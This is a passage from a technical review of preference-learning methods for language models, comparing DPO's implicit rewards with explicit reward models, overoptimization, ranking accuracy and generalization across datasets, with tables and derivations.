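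Their classifier subtracts the reference model's log-ratio, so these figures are implicit reward accuracy. The study therefore does not replicate the Pythia experiments, but it shows that a model's scoring of responses can improve separately from its writing. Tang and colleagues warn against concluding that better classification damages writing. Online training does not optimize for accuracy on any fixed dataset, because the pairs change as the model changes.

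They also tested how well the models classified pairs of their own responses. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, a perfect optimizer should classify its own responses correctly. None of the trained models, including the online ones with high win rates, did significantly better than chance. Low implicit reward accuracy therefore did not imply poor text, even when measured on responses that a model is likely to write.

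The researchers also tested why online training worked better. They shuffled all the pairs from an online run and used them for offline training. On most datasets the offline models still fell well short of the online ones, so a wider variety of responses did not fully explain the difference. Training offline on pairs written by the final online models also brought only a slight improvement, even though those models were much better than the starting model. Offline training did better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model. This fits the finding that ranking accuracy is more informative near the reference model, since a model can learn more directly from comparisons between responses it might write.

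Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison with models of up to 11 billion parameters, and the gap between online and offline training narrowed only slowly. They did not test the strongest models available at the time.

### Overoptimization and implicit reward accuracy

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested how implicit reward accuracy relates to win rate in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, a variant whose loss on a pair falls to zero once the margin reaches 1. They used seven values of $\beta$ for each combination of model size and method, for a total of 63 configurations. To measure win rate, they had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with ones written by people.

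As the models moved further from their reference models, win rate generally rose to a peak and then fell. Runs that allowed large movement often reached their best win rate after only a quarter of an epoch. Rafailov and colleagues fitted a formula that earlier research had used for overoptimization in RLHF:

$$W(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}]}$$

Here $W$ is the measure of quality, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. When $b$ is positive, the curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as the formula. The data are therefore better evidence for a peak followed by a decline than for this particular formula.

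For DPO and SLiC, implicit reward accuracy had little or no correlation with win rate. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, which came entirely from model size. Larger models both classified pairs better and wrote better summaries, but among models of the same size, accuracy and win rate had no discernible relationship. A correlation across models of different sizes is therefore weak evidence that improving a model's rankings would improve its text. Training loss predicted win rate no better than implicit reward accuracy did.

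These results also limit the practical value of the inequality between loss and accuracy that Wills and colleagues present. It applies only to pairs from the same distribution as the training comparisons, and the trained model may write responses very different from those in the comparisons.

Likelihood displacement does not explain the whole decline either, because win rate rose at first as the chosen responses lost probability, and fell only after their probability had dropped further.

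### What the loss leaves free

The DPO loss constrains only the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in a pair, but the quality of the text a model generates depends on the probabilities of all its possible responses.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. A is chosen, B is rejected, and C never appears in the data. All raters prefer A to B and B to C, and the baseline model always writes B. The table compares three possible results of training at $\beta=0.1$. A tie counts as half a win.

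| | A | B | C | Ranking of A and B | DPO loss | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Wrong | 0.693 | 40% |
| Trained model 1 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.40 | Correct | 0.608 | 52.5% |
| Trained model 2 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.92 | Correct | 0.608 | 7% |
| Trained model 3 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | Wrong | 0.664 | 70% |

Models 1 and 2 have the same loss and both rank the pair correctly, but model 2 almost always writes the worst response. Model 3 has a higher loss and ranks the pair wrongly, yet it has the best win rate because it rarely writes C.

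Rafailov and colleagues generalize this point to a whole dataset. Each preference pair constrains one difference between two log-probabilities, and there are far more possible responses than pairs, so many different models can have the same loss. They prove that, under certain conditions, infinitely many models minimize the loss while giving probability to responses outside the data. In their simplest example, response A is labeled better than response B once and worse once. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, any model that also gives them equal probability minimizes the loss, even if it almost always writes a third response, C.

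In a small experiment, Rafailov and colleagues trained a simple recurrent network to choose among three actions at each step, much as a language model chooses tokens. The data contained a single preference between two action sequences. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, as theory allows, while both sequences in the pair became less probable.

RLHF also overoptimizes, but differently. It scores the responses that the model currently writes, so the reward model will eventually score any response that becomes more probable, although it may misjudge it. Offline DPO has no such check. A language model's shared parameters normally help, because learning to prefer one helpful answer also affects similar answers. But the loss does not guarantee that this generalization is good, and the further the model moves during training, the more probability it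 can shift to untested responses. Chen and colleagues similarly speculate that pushing the margin too far damages writing ability that the model acquired in pre-training. Their experiments fit this explanation but do not test it separately.

### Ranking accuracy as a target

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that preference data alone can justify only one kind of score for a model's output, which is a form of win rate. Both had worked on the 2024 ranking study. They begin with two requirements:

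- If the model always writes one response and its competitor always writes another, the score must increase with the share of raters who prefer the model's response.
- If the model writes several responses, each must count in proportion to how often the model writes it. The same applies to the prompts and to the competitor's responses.

They prove that a score meets both requirements if and only if it has the form

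$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_0\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}\big[h\big(P(y\succ y_0\mid x)\big)\big]$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the competitor and $h$ is any strictly increasing function. For ordinary win rate, $h(p)=p$. Ranking accuracy fails the requirement about frequency because every pair in the dataset counts equally, including pairs of responses the model would almost never write. In the three-response example, models 1 and 2 both have a ranking accuracy of 100%.

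The requirements are reasonable for a score of a model's output quality. Other measures may still be useful for studying what training has changed, but the theorem is a strong reason not to optimize ranking accuracy for its own sake.

Zhang and Ranganath also show that fresh data cannot fully fix the DPO loss. Even if every pair came from the current model, the loss and the win rate could fall together, because the loss measures how well the model predicts raters' choices, not how well it writes responses they prefer. They recommend selecting DPO checkpoints by win rate, which would have avoided the late decline in the Pythia run.

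Training directly for win rate can produce a lower win rate than RLHF with a learned reward model. In an experiment with Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF, Zhang and Ranganath used a trained judge model to label the data and evaluate the results. RLHF with a learned reward model beat the starting model in 55% to 70% of comparisons, depending on $\beta$. When the judge supplied the training signal instead, the range fell to 42% to 55%, even though the same judge evaluated the results. Across their RLHF-style runs, training loss predicted win rate better than the choice of objective did, so optimization difficulties probably outweighed the benefits of a better objective.

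### Ranking accuracy as a diagnostic

Deng and colleagues view ranking accuracy more favorably, describing it as a predictor of performance within a certain range of KL divergence. Their method, AMaPO, replaces SimPO's fixed target margin with one that is larger for pairs ranked worse than the batch average and zero for the rest. The table gives ranking accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, followed by length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

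| Starting model | DPO | SimPO | AMaPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 69.7%, 15.1% | 78.0%, 21.5% | 79.3%, 24.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 64.7%, 18.2% | 78.1%, 22.0% | 77.3%, 26.4% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 82.2%, 26.8% | 81.4%, 32.1% | 82.9%, 34.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 79.2%, 40.3% | 84.5%, 44.7% | 84.0%, 46.1% |

DPO has the lowest win rate in every row and the lowest accuracy in three of the four. But SimPO and AMaPO train on length-normalized scores and DPO does not, so its accuracy may not be comparable with theirs. Comparing SimPO with AMaPO avoids this problem, but gives less support to the claim that better ranking brings better text. AMaPO has the higher win rate in all four rows but the higher accuracy in only two.

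Their test of different $\beta$ values is better evidence, because the method and starting model stay the same. With AMaPO on the Llama 3 8B base model, accuracy on held-out pairs and win rate both rose as $\beta$ increased, peaked at around 3, and then declined. But in the Pythia experiments, accuracy kept rising after the text had started to get worse. Higher ranking accuracy therefore does not show that a model generates better text, though a fall in accuracy may be a useful warning. Deng and colleagues also report that some models ranked pairs well before preference training but did not do correspondingly well on other tasks.

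Ranking accuracy is more clearly useful for questions about particular responses. Measuring it takes little compute because it requires only the probabilities of existing texts, with no generation or judging. It can show whether a model still ranks an unsafe answer above a refusal, or whether its probabilities would select the better of two finished candidates. Chen and colleagues also raise the concern that poor rankings could reinforce themselves when models judge other models' responses or train on their own judgments. However, many such models judge by writing out a verdict instead of comparing probabilities, and ranking accuracy does not directly test that ability.

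Chen and colleagues also suggest watching for when win rate and ranking accuracy begin to diverge, then adding new preference pairs generated by the current model. This is plausible because Tang and colleagues found an advantage for pairs close to the starting model, but neither study tested the divergence as a signal for when to collect new data.

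## Implicit and explicit reward models trained on the same data

A DPO-trained model's implicit reward can also score other models' responses, and developers use these scores to label new pairs for further training. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained implicit and explicit reward models on the same comparisons and tested both on new pairs. The two were about equally accurate on pairs from the training source, but the implicit reward was about 3 percentage points less accurate than the explicit model on pairs from other sources.

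### The main comparison

Lin and colleagues started with instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. They trained each model both with DPO and as an explicit reward model, separately on UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF and Arena (conversations in which people compared two chatbots' answers). They tested every trained model on held-out pairs from its own source and on five other datasets: the two sources it had not trained on, Nectar (chat responses compared by GPT-4), WebGPT (answers to questions from a Reddit forum) and a set of summaries compared by people.

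The table gives average accuracies over three random seeds. The last column is the explicit model's lead on the five other datasets, in percentage points.

| Model | Trained on | Same source: implicit | Same source: explicit | Other sources: implicit | Other sources: explicit | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Arena | 74.6% | 75.3% | 59.2% | 62.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma-2B | HH-RLHF | 70.8% | 70.8% | 59.7% | 64.1% | 4.4 |
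| Gemma-2B | UltraFeedback | 74.8% | 77.5% | 62.0% | 65.6% | 3.6 |
| Gemma-7B | Arena | 81.2% | 79.1% | 64.3% | 65.3% | 1.0 |
| Gemma-7B | HH-RLHF | 75.3% | 71.7% | 66.3% | 68.3% | 2.0 |
| Gemma-7B | UltraFeedback | 79.9% | 82.5% | 67.7% | 69.0% | 1.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Arena | 81.1% | 78.8% | 62.6% | 64.6% | 2.0 |
| Mistral-7B | HH-RLHF | 70.7% | 72.3% | 63.2% | 68.1% | 4.9 |
| Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | 81.7% | 81.6% | 66.4% | 69.2% | 2.8 |

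Averaged over the nine rows, both kinds of model rank about 77% of the same-source pairs correctly. On the other datasets, the implicit rewards average 63.5% and the explicit models 66.3%, which agrees with the mean loss of 3 points that the paper reports. The change of data has a much larger effect than the difference between the two kinds of model, lowering accuracy by 10 points for the explicit models and 13 for the implicit rewards.

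Lin and colleagues also found that the explicit model beat the implicit one in 52% of the same-source comparisons and 95% of the others. A win rate doesn't measure the size of each win, so a small but consistent lead can produce a very high rate. The exact percentages match 11 and 20 wins out of 21. Three models, three training sets and three seeds would give 27 comparisons, so the count may leave out some runs.

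The paper gives the maximum loss as 7 points, but it is unclear where this figure comes from. No lead in the table above exceeds 4.9 points, and the largest in the detailed results for Gemma-2B is 5.0. The closest published figure is a 6.9-point difference in average score on RewardBench, which is not one of the five settings in the paper's summary.

A 3-point average loss is modest. Out of 100 pairs from an unfamiliar dataset, the explicit model would misrank about 34 and the implicit reward about 37. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, by Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), rates generalization to unfamiliar data as "Strong" for RLHF and "Weak" for DPO, a sharper contrast than these measurements support.

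The loss is also distinct from the ranking accuracies below 60% in Chen and colleagues' survey. On held-out HH-RLHF pairs, the implicit rewards trained on that dataset reach 71% to 75%, whereas the raw probabilities of all fourteen models in the survey ranked only about 46% of HH-RLHF pairs correctly. The two studies used different models, but the implicit reward is also less affected by length than raw probability is. A DPO model can therefore rank most pairs wrongly by probability and still rank pairs fairly well by implicit reward.

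### Results on each dataset

For Gemma-2B, the paper also reports accuracy on every dataset. Each cell below gives the implicit reward's accuracy, then the explicit model's, with parentheses marking results on data from the training source.

| Trained on | UltraFeedback | HH-RLHF | Arena | Nectar | WebGPT | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | (74.2 / 77.7%) | 56.8 / 58.0% | 71.1 / 74.4% | 65.4 / 69.7% | 57.3 / 62.2% | 60.6 / 62.5% |
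| HH-RLHF | 60.1 / 63.9% | (70.8 / 70.4%) | 62.6 / 67.4% | 64.0 / 68.9% | 59.6 / 59.5% | 56.5 / 55.2% |
| Arena | 67.0 / 66.2% | 52.4 / 54.2% | (72.9 / 74.1%) | 68.8 / 67.8% | 58.6 / 59.1% | 55.2 / 58.7% |

The explicit model leads in 11 of the 15 comparisons on other sources (73%), so the 95% win rate probably counts averages over the five datasets, which hide the exceptions. The implicit reward wins the other four comparisons by at most 1.3 points, and one of them by less than 0.1. The explicit model's largest leads are close to 5 points.

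These figures differ from the averages in the first table. For the models trained on Arena, the explicit model's lead, averaged over the five datasets, is 0.8 points in the detailed results but 3.0 in the first table. For HH-RLHF, it is 2.4 instead of 4.4. The detailed results have no error margins and may come from a single seed. If so, the choice of seed can change the lead by about as much as the average lead itself.

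Lin and colleagues suggest that the implicit reward falls furthest behind the explicit one when the test data differ most from the training data. As evidence, they note that the implicit reward trained on HH-RLHF trails by almost 5 points on Nectar and Arena, while the one trained on Arena leads on Nectar, another chat dataset. The rest of the table fits this explanation poorly. Summaries differ greatly from HH-RLHF's conversations, yet the implicit reward trained on HH-RLHF is more accurate on them. Nectar takes some of its prompts from UltraFeedback, but the explicit model trained on UltraFeedback leads by 4.3 points on Nectar.

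Switching datasets can also change who judged the responses. GPT-4 compared the responses in UltraFeedback and Nectar, while people compared those in the other four datasets. A model trained on human choices may therefore lose accuracy on Nectar partly because GPT-4's choices differ from people's, and not only because the text is unfamiliar.

### Prompt shift and response shift

Two further tests with Gemma-2B kept the source of the judgments fixed. In a prompt shift, the test prompts come from a different distribution than the training prompts. To create one, Lin and colleagues trained both kinds of model on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The same group of people judged all the summaries.

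In a response shift, the prompts come from the same distribution but a different model writes the responses. The researchers trained both kinds of reward model on UltraFeedback and tested them on its validation prompts, with new responses from Llama 3 8B Instruct and from a Llama 3 8B model trained with several rounds of DPO. GPT-4 compared these responses using UltraFeedback's protocol.

The implicit reward was less accurate than the explicit reward model under both kinds of shift. The paper presents these results as bars without numerical values, so the direction of the difference is clearer than its size. The explicit model was more accurate even when the judges stayed the same.

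The response-shift test isolates the effect of its shift better than the prompt-shift test does, because changing the prompts also changes the responses. A summary of a news article, for example, contains different names, subjects and phrases from a summary of a Reddit post. In a later comparison, Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of model on chat data and found the implicit reward about as accurate as the explicit one, or more so, on mathematics and code, so the implicit reward is not at a disadvantage under every change of subject.

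### Training settings and other limits

The two kinds of model were trained on the same data but with different settings. The explicit models trained for one epoch at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$. The DPO models trained for two epochs at $1\times10^{-6}$, with $\beta=0.03$, and needed about twice as much computing time. Lin and colleagues searched for the settings that gave the highest validation accuracy on UltraFeedback with the two Gemma models, then used them for every model and dataset.

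Separate tuning is reasonable because the same learning rate affects the two rewards differently, but settings chosen on UltraFeedback may not suit Arena, which is much smaller. For Gemma-7B, the published DPO settings gave validation accuracies from 78.1% to 80.5%, a range of 2.4 points, and the explicit model's settings gave 80.0% to 81.4%. A poor choice of settings could therefore produce a difference almost as large as the average drop in accuracy on other datasets.

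The researchers tuned both methods on UltraFeedback. Among models trained on that dataset, the explicit model still leads on other sources by 3.6, 1.3 and 2.8 points, so poorly transferred settings cannot explain the whole difference. But in two of these three cases it also leads by more than 2.5 points on UltraFeedback itself, so part of its advantage in those cases may have little to do with unfamiliar data. Razin and colleagues likewise found that explicit models trained on UltraFeedback were more accurate on new pairs from the same dataset.

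The evidence of a generalization problem is clearer for models whose implicit reward is more accurate than the explicit model on the training dataset. When Gemma-7B is trained on HH-RLHF, its implicit reward is 3.6 points more accurate than the explicit model on HH-RLHF but 2.0 points less accurate on other datasets. Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B show the same reversal when trained on Arena, although for Gemma-7B the differences are smaller than the variation between seeds. A second pass through the data might itself cause such a reversal by fitting a model more closely to the training dataset. Testing both methods on the other datasets at several training lengths could settle this.

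The study also covers too few model sizes to establish whether the explicit model's lead shrinks as models grow. Its average lead on other sources falls from 3.7 points for Gemma-2B to 1.4 for Gemma-7B, but it is 3.2 points for Mistral-7B, which is similar in size to Gemma-7B. The study included no larger models.

All the training data were in English and covered chat, instruction following and summarization. Lin and colleagues leave code, reasoning and other languages to future work. They also note that the models' pre-training data are not public, which makes it hard to control for what each model had already been trained on. On RewardBench, which includes reasoning tasks, Gemma-2B's implicit reward had a higher average score than the explicit reward model when both were trained on Arena, but a lower one when they were trained on HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback.

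### Labeling pairs for further training

A small loss of accuracy could still matter if developers use the reward to create new training data. Lin and colleagues tested this with iterative DPO, in which a model repeatedly trains on pairs of its own responses. They first trained Gemma-2B with DPO on UltraFeedback. The model then wrote eight responses to each prompt in a new set, and a reward model scored them. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. The researchers trained the model on these pairs with DPO and repeated the cycle once.

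One version of the experiment used scores from the explicit reward model, and the other used the implicit reward of the first DPO model. The table shows length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval.

| Source of the labels | Before training | After the first DPO run | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward model | 5.88% | 10.09% | 13.56% | 13.86% |
| Implicit reward | 5.88% | 10.09% | 11.02% | 11.13% |

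Labels from the explicit model added 3.8 points to the win rate of the first DPO run, and labels from the implicit reward added 1.0. Almost all of the improvement came in the first round. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so each win rate has a margin of error of roughly 2 points, and the paper does not report repeated runs. The gain from implicit labels could therefore be due to chance. The 2.7-point difference between the two final models is larger but still needs replication.

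The paper attributes this difference to the explicit model's greater robustness to new prompts and responses. That is plausible, but for Gemma-2B trained on UltraFeedback, the explicit model was also 2.7 points more accurate on familiar data, so it may have been a better labeler in general. In the first round, the implicit reward also compares responses from the model that defines it. Tang and colleagues' models were not clearly more accurate than chance on such pairs, so this task may be especially hard for an implicit reward.

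Lin and colleagues conclude that their results suggest potential benefits of reinforcement learning over the simpler DPO approach. Their training experiment compared two versions of DPO training that differed only in the source of the labels, so it did not include reinforcement learning. The experiment supports adding an explicit reward model to iterative DPO, which the paper also recommends.

An implicit reward may work better as a labeler if it is corrected first. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) describes a similar procedure that uses no outside feedback after the first DPO run. The procedure adjusts the implicit reward for length before choosing the best and worst responses, and the paper calls this adjustment critical. Lin and colleagues made no such adjustment.

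A newer experiment matches the training settings more closely. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, trained Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters on HH-RLHF. The explicit and implicit models started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and used the same optimizer, learning rate and batch size. A separate reward model based on Mistral 7B relabeled the pairs and judged the results, so every pair had a known preference probability. The explicit models classified newly generated responses more accurately than the implicit models, and their predicted probabilities were closer to the known ones.

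The comparison is not entirely fair even with identical settings, since Lin and colleagues' search found different best learning rates for the two methods. The judge was also a separately trained reward model, so an explicit model may find its preferences easier to imitate. In addition, the paper's formula for the implicit preference probability omits $\beta$. This does not affect which response ranks higher, but if training used a $\beta$ below 1 and the calculation followed the formula, the implicit model's predicted probabilities would look too extreme.

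Zhang and colleagues use the result to explain part of the advantage of online training that Tang and colleagues had observed. To separate the effect of the explicit reward model from that of the new responses, they developed a method that keeps the original pairs but also trains DPO on the explicit model's predicted preference probabilities. It performed about as well as iterative DPO and took about 42% less training time, which suggests that much of the advantage does not require new responses. Some of the benefit may come from using probabilities rather than from the explicit model's accuracy on unfamiliar text. Fixed labels encourage unlimited margins, and predicted probabilities avoid this, which would help even on familiar pairs.

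## Paraphrased responses and reliance on particular tokens

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin and colleagues investigated why implicit and explicit reward models differ in accuracy. They concluded that an implicit reward depends more on the particular words of a response than an explicit one does, so it often misranks responses that express a familiar meaning in different words. Before testing this, they examined a rival explanation, that the model behind an implicit reward must learn to write good responses and not only to recognize them.

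### The generation–verification explanation

RLHF tends to produce better language models than DPO. This is puzzling because RLHF's reward model learns from the same pairs as DPO and cannot add any information about what people prefer. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that the two methods reach the same solution if optimization is perfect and the reward models can express exactly the same rewards as the language models. The paper explains RLHF's advantage by a generation–verification gap, which means that checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a sudoku puzzle.

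Swamy and colleagues suggest that people's preferences often follow a fairly simple rule, even when writing a response that satisfies it is complicated. Neural networks tend to need less data to learn simple functions. RLHF first finds a simple reward function and then looks for a language model that is optimal for it, whereas DPO has to search among all language models from the start.

This argument is mainly about the text that trained models write, but the paper also applies it to the accuracy of reward models. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts and compared three kinds of reward: an explicit reward, a response's log-probability without a reference model, and DPO's implicit reward. On held-out pairs, the explicit reward was the most accurate and DPO's was the least accurate. The rewards ranked in the same order when used to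 pick the best of many new summaries.

They say this is because, in an optimal model, the probability of a token reflects the rewards of all the responses that could follow from it. Learning these probabilities therefore amounts to learning to generate good responses, while an explicit reward model only has to judge a finished one.

### A verifier that cannot generate

Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward can assign higher scores to correct responses than to incorrect ones even if its model almost never generates the correct ones. They consider tasks in which every response is either correct or incorrect, and call a reward a verifier with margin $\delta$ if every correct response scores at least $\delta$ higher than every incorrect response to the same prompt.

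The proof constructs such a model from the reference model. It multiplies the probability of every correct response by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, leaves the incorrect ones alone, and divides everything by the new total. The division changes all implicit rewards for a prompt by the same amount, so correct responses score exactly $\delta$ higher. The total is greater than one, so the probability of writing any correct response satisfies

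$$\pi(\mathcal{C}(x)\mid x)\;\le\;e^{\delta/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(\mathcal{C}(x)\mid x)$$

where $\mathcal{C}(x)$ is the set of correct responses. With $\beta=0.1$ and a margin of 0.1, the factor is about 2.7. If the reference model solves a problem once in a million attempts, the new model solves it fewer than three times in a million, yet its implicit reward ranks every pair correctly.

The result is limited because the required increase in the odds of writing a correct response grows quickly with the margin. By the definition of a verifier, a margin of $\delta$ requires these odds to rise by a factor of at least $e^{\delta/\beta}$. At $\beta=0.01$, the value in the paper's experiments, a margin of 1 would require a factor of about $10^{43}$, and the model would then solve almost any problem. Perfect accuracy needs only a tiny margin, but a model that ranked correct responses above every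 possible incorrect response by a large margin would also have to be able to generate correct responses.

Preference pairs cover far fewer responses than that. Suppose a model writes exactly like its reference model, except that after a complete but incorrect answer it gives the end-of-response marker half the usual probability. Its implicit reward is zero for a correct answer and slightly negative for an incorrect one, so the reward ranks all such pairs correctly, even though the model produces correct answers no more often than the reference model does.

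The theorem shows that suitable models exist, but not that training finds them, so it cannot settle Swamy and colleagues' claim about how much data learning requires. Razin and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment on Hamiltonian cycles, which are closed routes through a graph that visit every vertex exactly once. Checking a proposed cycle only requires looking up its edges, but unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a Hamiltonian cycle in every graph that has one.

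They trained Pythia 1B on 1,000 graphs with ten vertices each. The chosen response listed the vertices in an order that formed a Hamiltonian cycle, and the rejected response listed them in an order that did not.

| | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training graphs | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on 200 new graphs | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Correct cycles generated | Not applicable | 0 |

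The 1.3-point difference in test accuracy amounts to fewer than three graphs, so the two rewards did about equally well. The researchers sampled one answer per graph in each of three runs, and none of these 3,600 answers was correct, so the true success rate is probably below 0.1%. The model learned to verify answers without learning to generate them, even if some of the failures were in format. Format failures are possible because both responses in every pair were well-formed lists, so DPO gave the model little signal to write one.

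The experiment shows that a generation–verification gap does not always make an implicit reward less accurate. However, it covers one artificial task with an exact rule, and preferences between summaries have no such rule. The gap could still make some implicit rewards harder to learn, but it is no longer a sufficient explanation of low accuracy.

### What remains of the account of DPO and RLHF

Razin and colleagues accept that generation–verification gaps may explain why RLHF produces better language models than DPO. Their objection is about the accuracy of the rewards.

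Swamy and colleagues trained language models with DPO as the optimizer throughout, so that the optimizer could not explain the results. In the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries per prompt, and an explicit reward model chose the best and worst as a new pair. This training produced better summaries than ordinary DPO did, with no additional human judgments. Its win rate stayed 10 to 12 points higher as the researchers varied the amount of preference data. Reward models much smaller than the language model also picked summaries nearly as well as reward models of the same size as the language model, which suggests that judging a summary is simpler than writing one.

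The researchers designed two further tests to remove the gap. In the first, the summaries were only two words long, so writing one should be about as easy as judging one. The online step then improved win rate by about 1 point at most. In the second, they replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, a metric that counts how many words of a human-written summary appear in the same order in the model's summary. A reward model would need to encode the human summary to predict this score, and a language model that encoded the same information could simply reproduce the summary. The online step brought no improvement in this test.

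Razin and colleagues suggest that reliance on particular words may be another reason DPO underperforms RLHF. The ROUGE-L result fits this explanation too, because the metric scores exact word matches, so a reward that depends on wording would lose little. The two-word result supports Swamy and colleagues more clearly. Short summaries can express the same idea without sharing any words, so reliance on wording should still have left room for improvement.

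### How an update changes each reward

To see why wording might matter, Razin and colleagues calculated how training on one pair changes the reward of another response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$. They assumed that the hidden representations stay fixed and that training updates only the last layer, which is the vector $\mathbf{u}$ in an explicit reward model and the set of token vectors in a language model.

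For the explicit reward, a gradient step on the pair $(y_w,y_l)$ gives

$$\Delta r_{\text{explicit}}(\bar x,\bar y)=\eta\,g\,\big\langle\mathbf{h}_{\bar x,\bar y},\;\mathbf{h}_{x,y_w}-\mathbf{h}_{x,y_l}\big\rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the pair's gradient weight. The reward of $\bar y$ rises if its representation is more closely aligned with that of the chosen response than with that of the rejected one. Wording affects this change only through the representations. Since language models tend to represent similar meanings in similar ways, what the model learns about one response should carry over to its paraphrases.

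For the implicit reward, the change adds up a contribution from every combination of a token in $\bar y$ and a token in the training pair:

$$\Delta r_{\text{implicit}}(\bar x,\bar y)\approx\eta\,g\,\beta^2\Big[\sum_{k,j}\rho_{k,j}(y_w)\,\langle\mathbf{h}_{\bar x,\bar y_{<k}},\mathbf{h}_{x,y_{w,<j}}\rangle-\sum_{k,j}\rho_{k,j}(y_l)\,\langle\mathbf{h}_{\bar x,\bar y_{<k}},\mathbf{h}_{x,y_{l,<j}}\rangle\Big]$$

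The inner products again measure how similar the contexts are, but each has a coefficient that depends on the tokens that come next. For a training response $v$, the coefficient is

$$\rho_{k,j}(v)=\mathbb{1}[\bar y_k=v_j]-\pi_\theta(\bar y_k\mid x,v_{<j})-\pi_\theta(v_j\mid\bar x,\bar y_{<k})+\sum_z\pi_\theta(z\mid\bar x,\bar y_{<k})\,\pi_\theta(z\mid x,v_{<j})$$

The first term is 1 if the two tokens are identical and 0 otherwise. The next two subtract the probability of each token in the other's context, and the last measures how similar the two next-token distributions are. The coefficient is positive if the tokens match, but often negative if they differ and each would fit well in the other's place, as with synonyms.

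Suppose a model answers a question with one token and gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, "sure" 0.3, "no" 0.1 and "never" 0.1. It is then trained on one prompt to prefer "yes" to "no". The table shows the effect on a similar prompt with the same hidden representation and the same probabilities. The last column gives the change in implicit reward, omitting a positive factor common to all rows.

| Token | Coefficient with "yes" (chosen) | Coefficient with "no" (rejected) | Change in reward |
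|---|---|---|---|
| yes | +0.36 | −0.24 | +0.60 |
| sure | −0.44 | −0.04 | −0.40 |
| no | −0.24 | +1.16 | −1.40 |
| never | −0.24 | +0.16 | −0.40 |

The reward of "sure" falls, although "sure" means nearly the same as "yes". Token probabilities sum to one, and part of the increase for "yes" comes from "sure". The reward of "never" falls by the same amount, so the update does not train the implicit reward to prefer either one. An explicit reward model would learn to prefer "sure" if it represented "sure" similarly to "yes" and "never" similarly to "no".

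### Unfamiliar tokens and unfamiliar prompts

Razin and colleagues turn this into a theorem about complete training runs. It makes the following assumptions:

- Hidden representations stay fixed during training.
- Every training response is a single token.
- Both kinds of reward model can rank all the training pairs correctly.
- Training uses gradient descent with a sufficiently small learning rate, and the reference model is the model from which training starts.

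They then test the models on pairs of single tokens that never appeared as responses in training. The implicit reward has an accuracy of exactly 50% on these pairs throughout training, for any prompt and any hidden representations. Training never updates these tokens' vectors, so their log-probabilities all shift by the same amount and the two tokens in each pair always have equal implicit rewards, as "sure" and "never" do in the table.

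The explicit reward can do better. Its vector $\mathbf{u}$ gradually turns towards the direction that separates the chosen from the rejected training responses by the widest margin. The theorem guarantees that the explicit reward eventually ranks a new pair correctly if this direction does. How often the direction ranks new pairs correctly depends on the quality of the representations, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any particular accuracy.

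The assumption of fixed representations is strong. Training all layers also changes the hidden representation, as in likelihood displacement, so "sure" could rise along with "yes" if their vectors are similar. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that these extra effects exist and are hard to interpret. They rely on experiments that train all the parameters to show that the effects don't cancel the predicted weakness.

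Im and Li (2024), in *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, reach a more favorable result under similar conditions. They also train only the last layer and prove their main results for single-token responses, but they test the implicit reward on unfamiliar prompts with familiar responses. In their example, a model answers whether it would say a given statement, and the statements express $K$ different values, such as caution about risk. For each value, one cluster of prompts agrees with it and another conflicts with it, and all prompts in a cluster have the same chosen and rejected responses. The result requires the hidden representations of different values to lie in nearly independent directions.

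With $Q$ training examples per cluster, Im and Li prove that, with high probability, the implicit reward's error rate on new prompts is at most

$$2KQ^2e^{-Q/45}$$

For ten values, this bound falls to 5% at about 880 examples per cluster. The number of examples required per value grows logarithmically with the number of values.

The mechanism is the same in both theorems. In Im and Li's analysis, the influence of one training pair on another is the similarity of their prompts multiplied by a measure of the overlap between their responses. The overlap is 2 if the pairs have the same chosen and rejected tokens, and 0 if they have no tokens in common. Training therefore helps the model rank familiar responses to a new prompt, but not a pair of unfamiliar responses. Real test data usually fall in between, with new responses made up mostly of common words.

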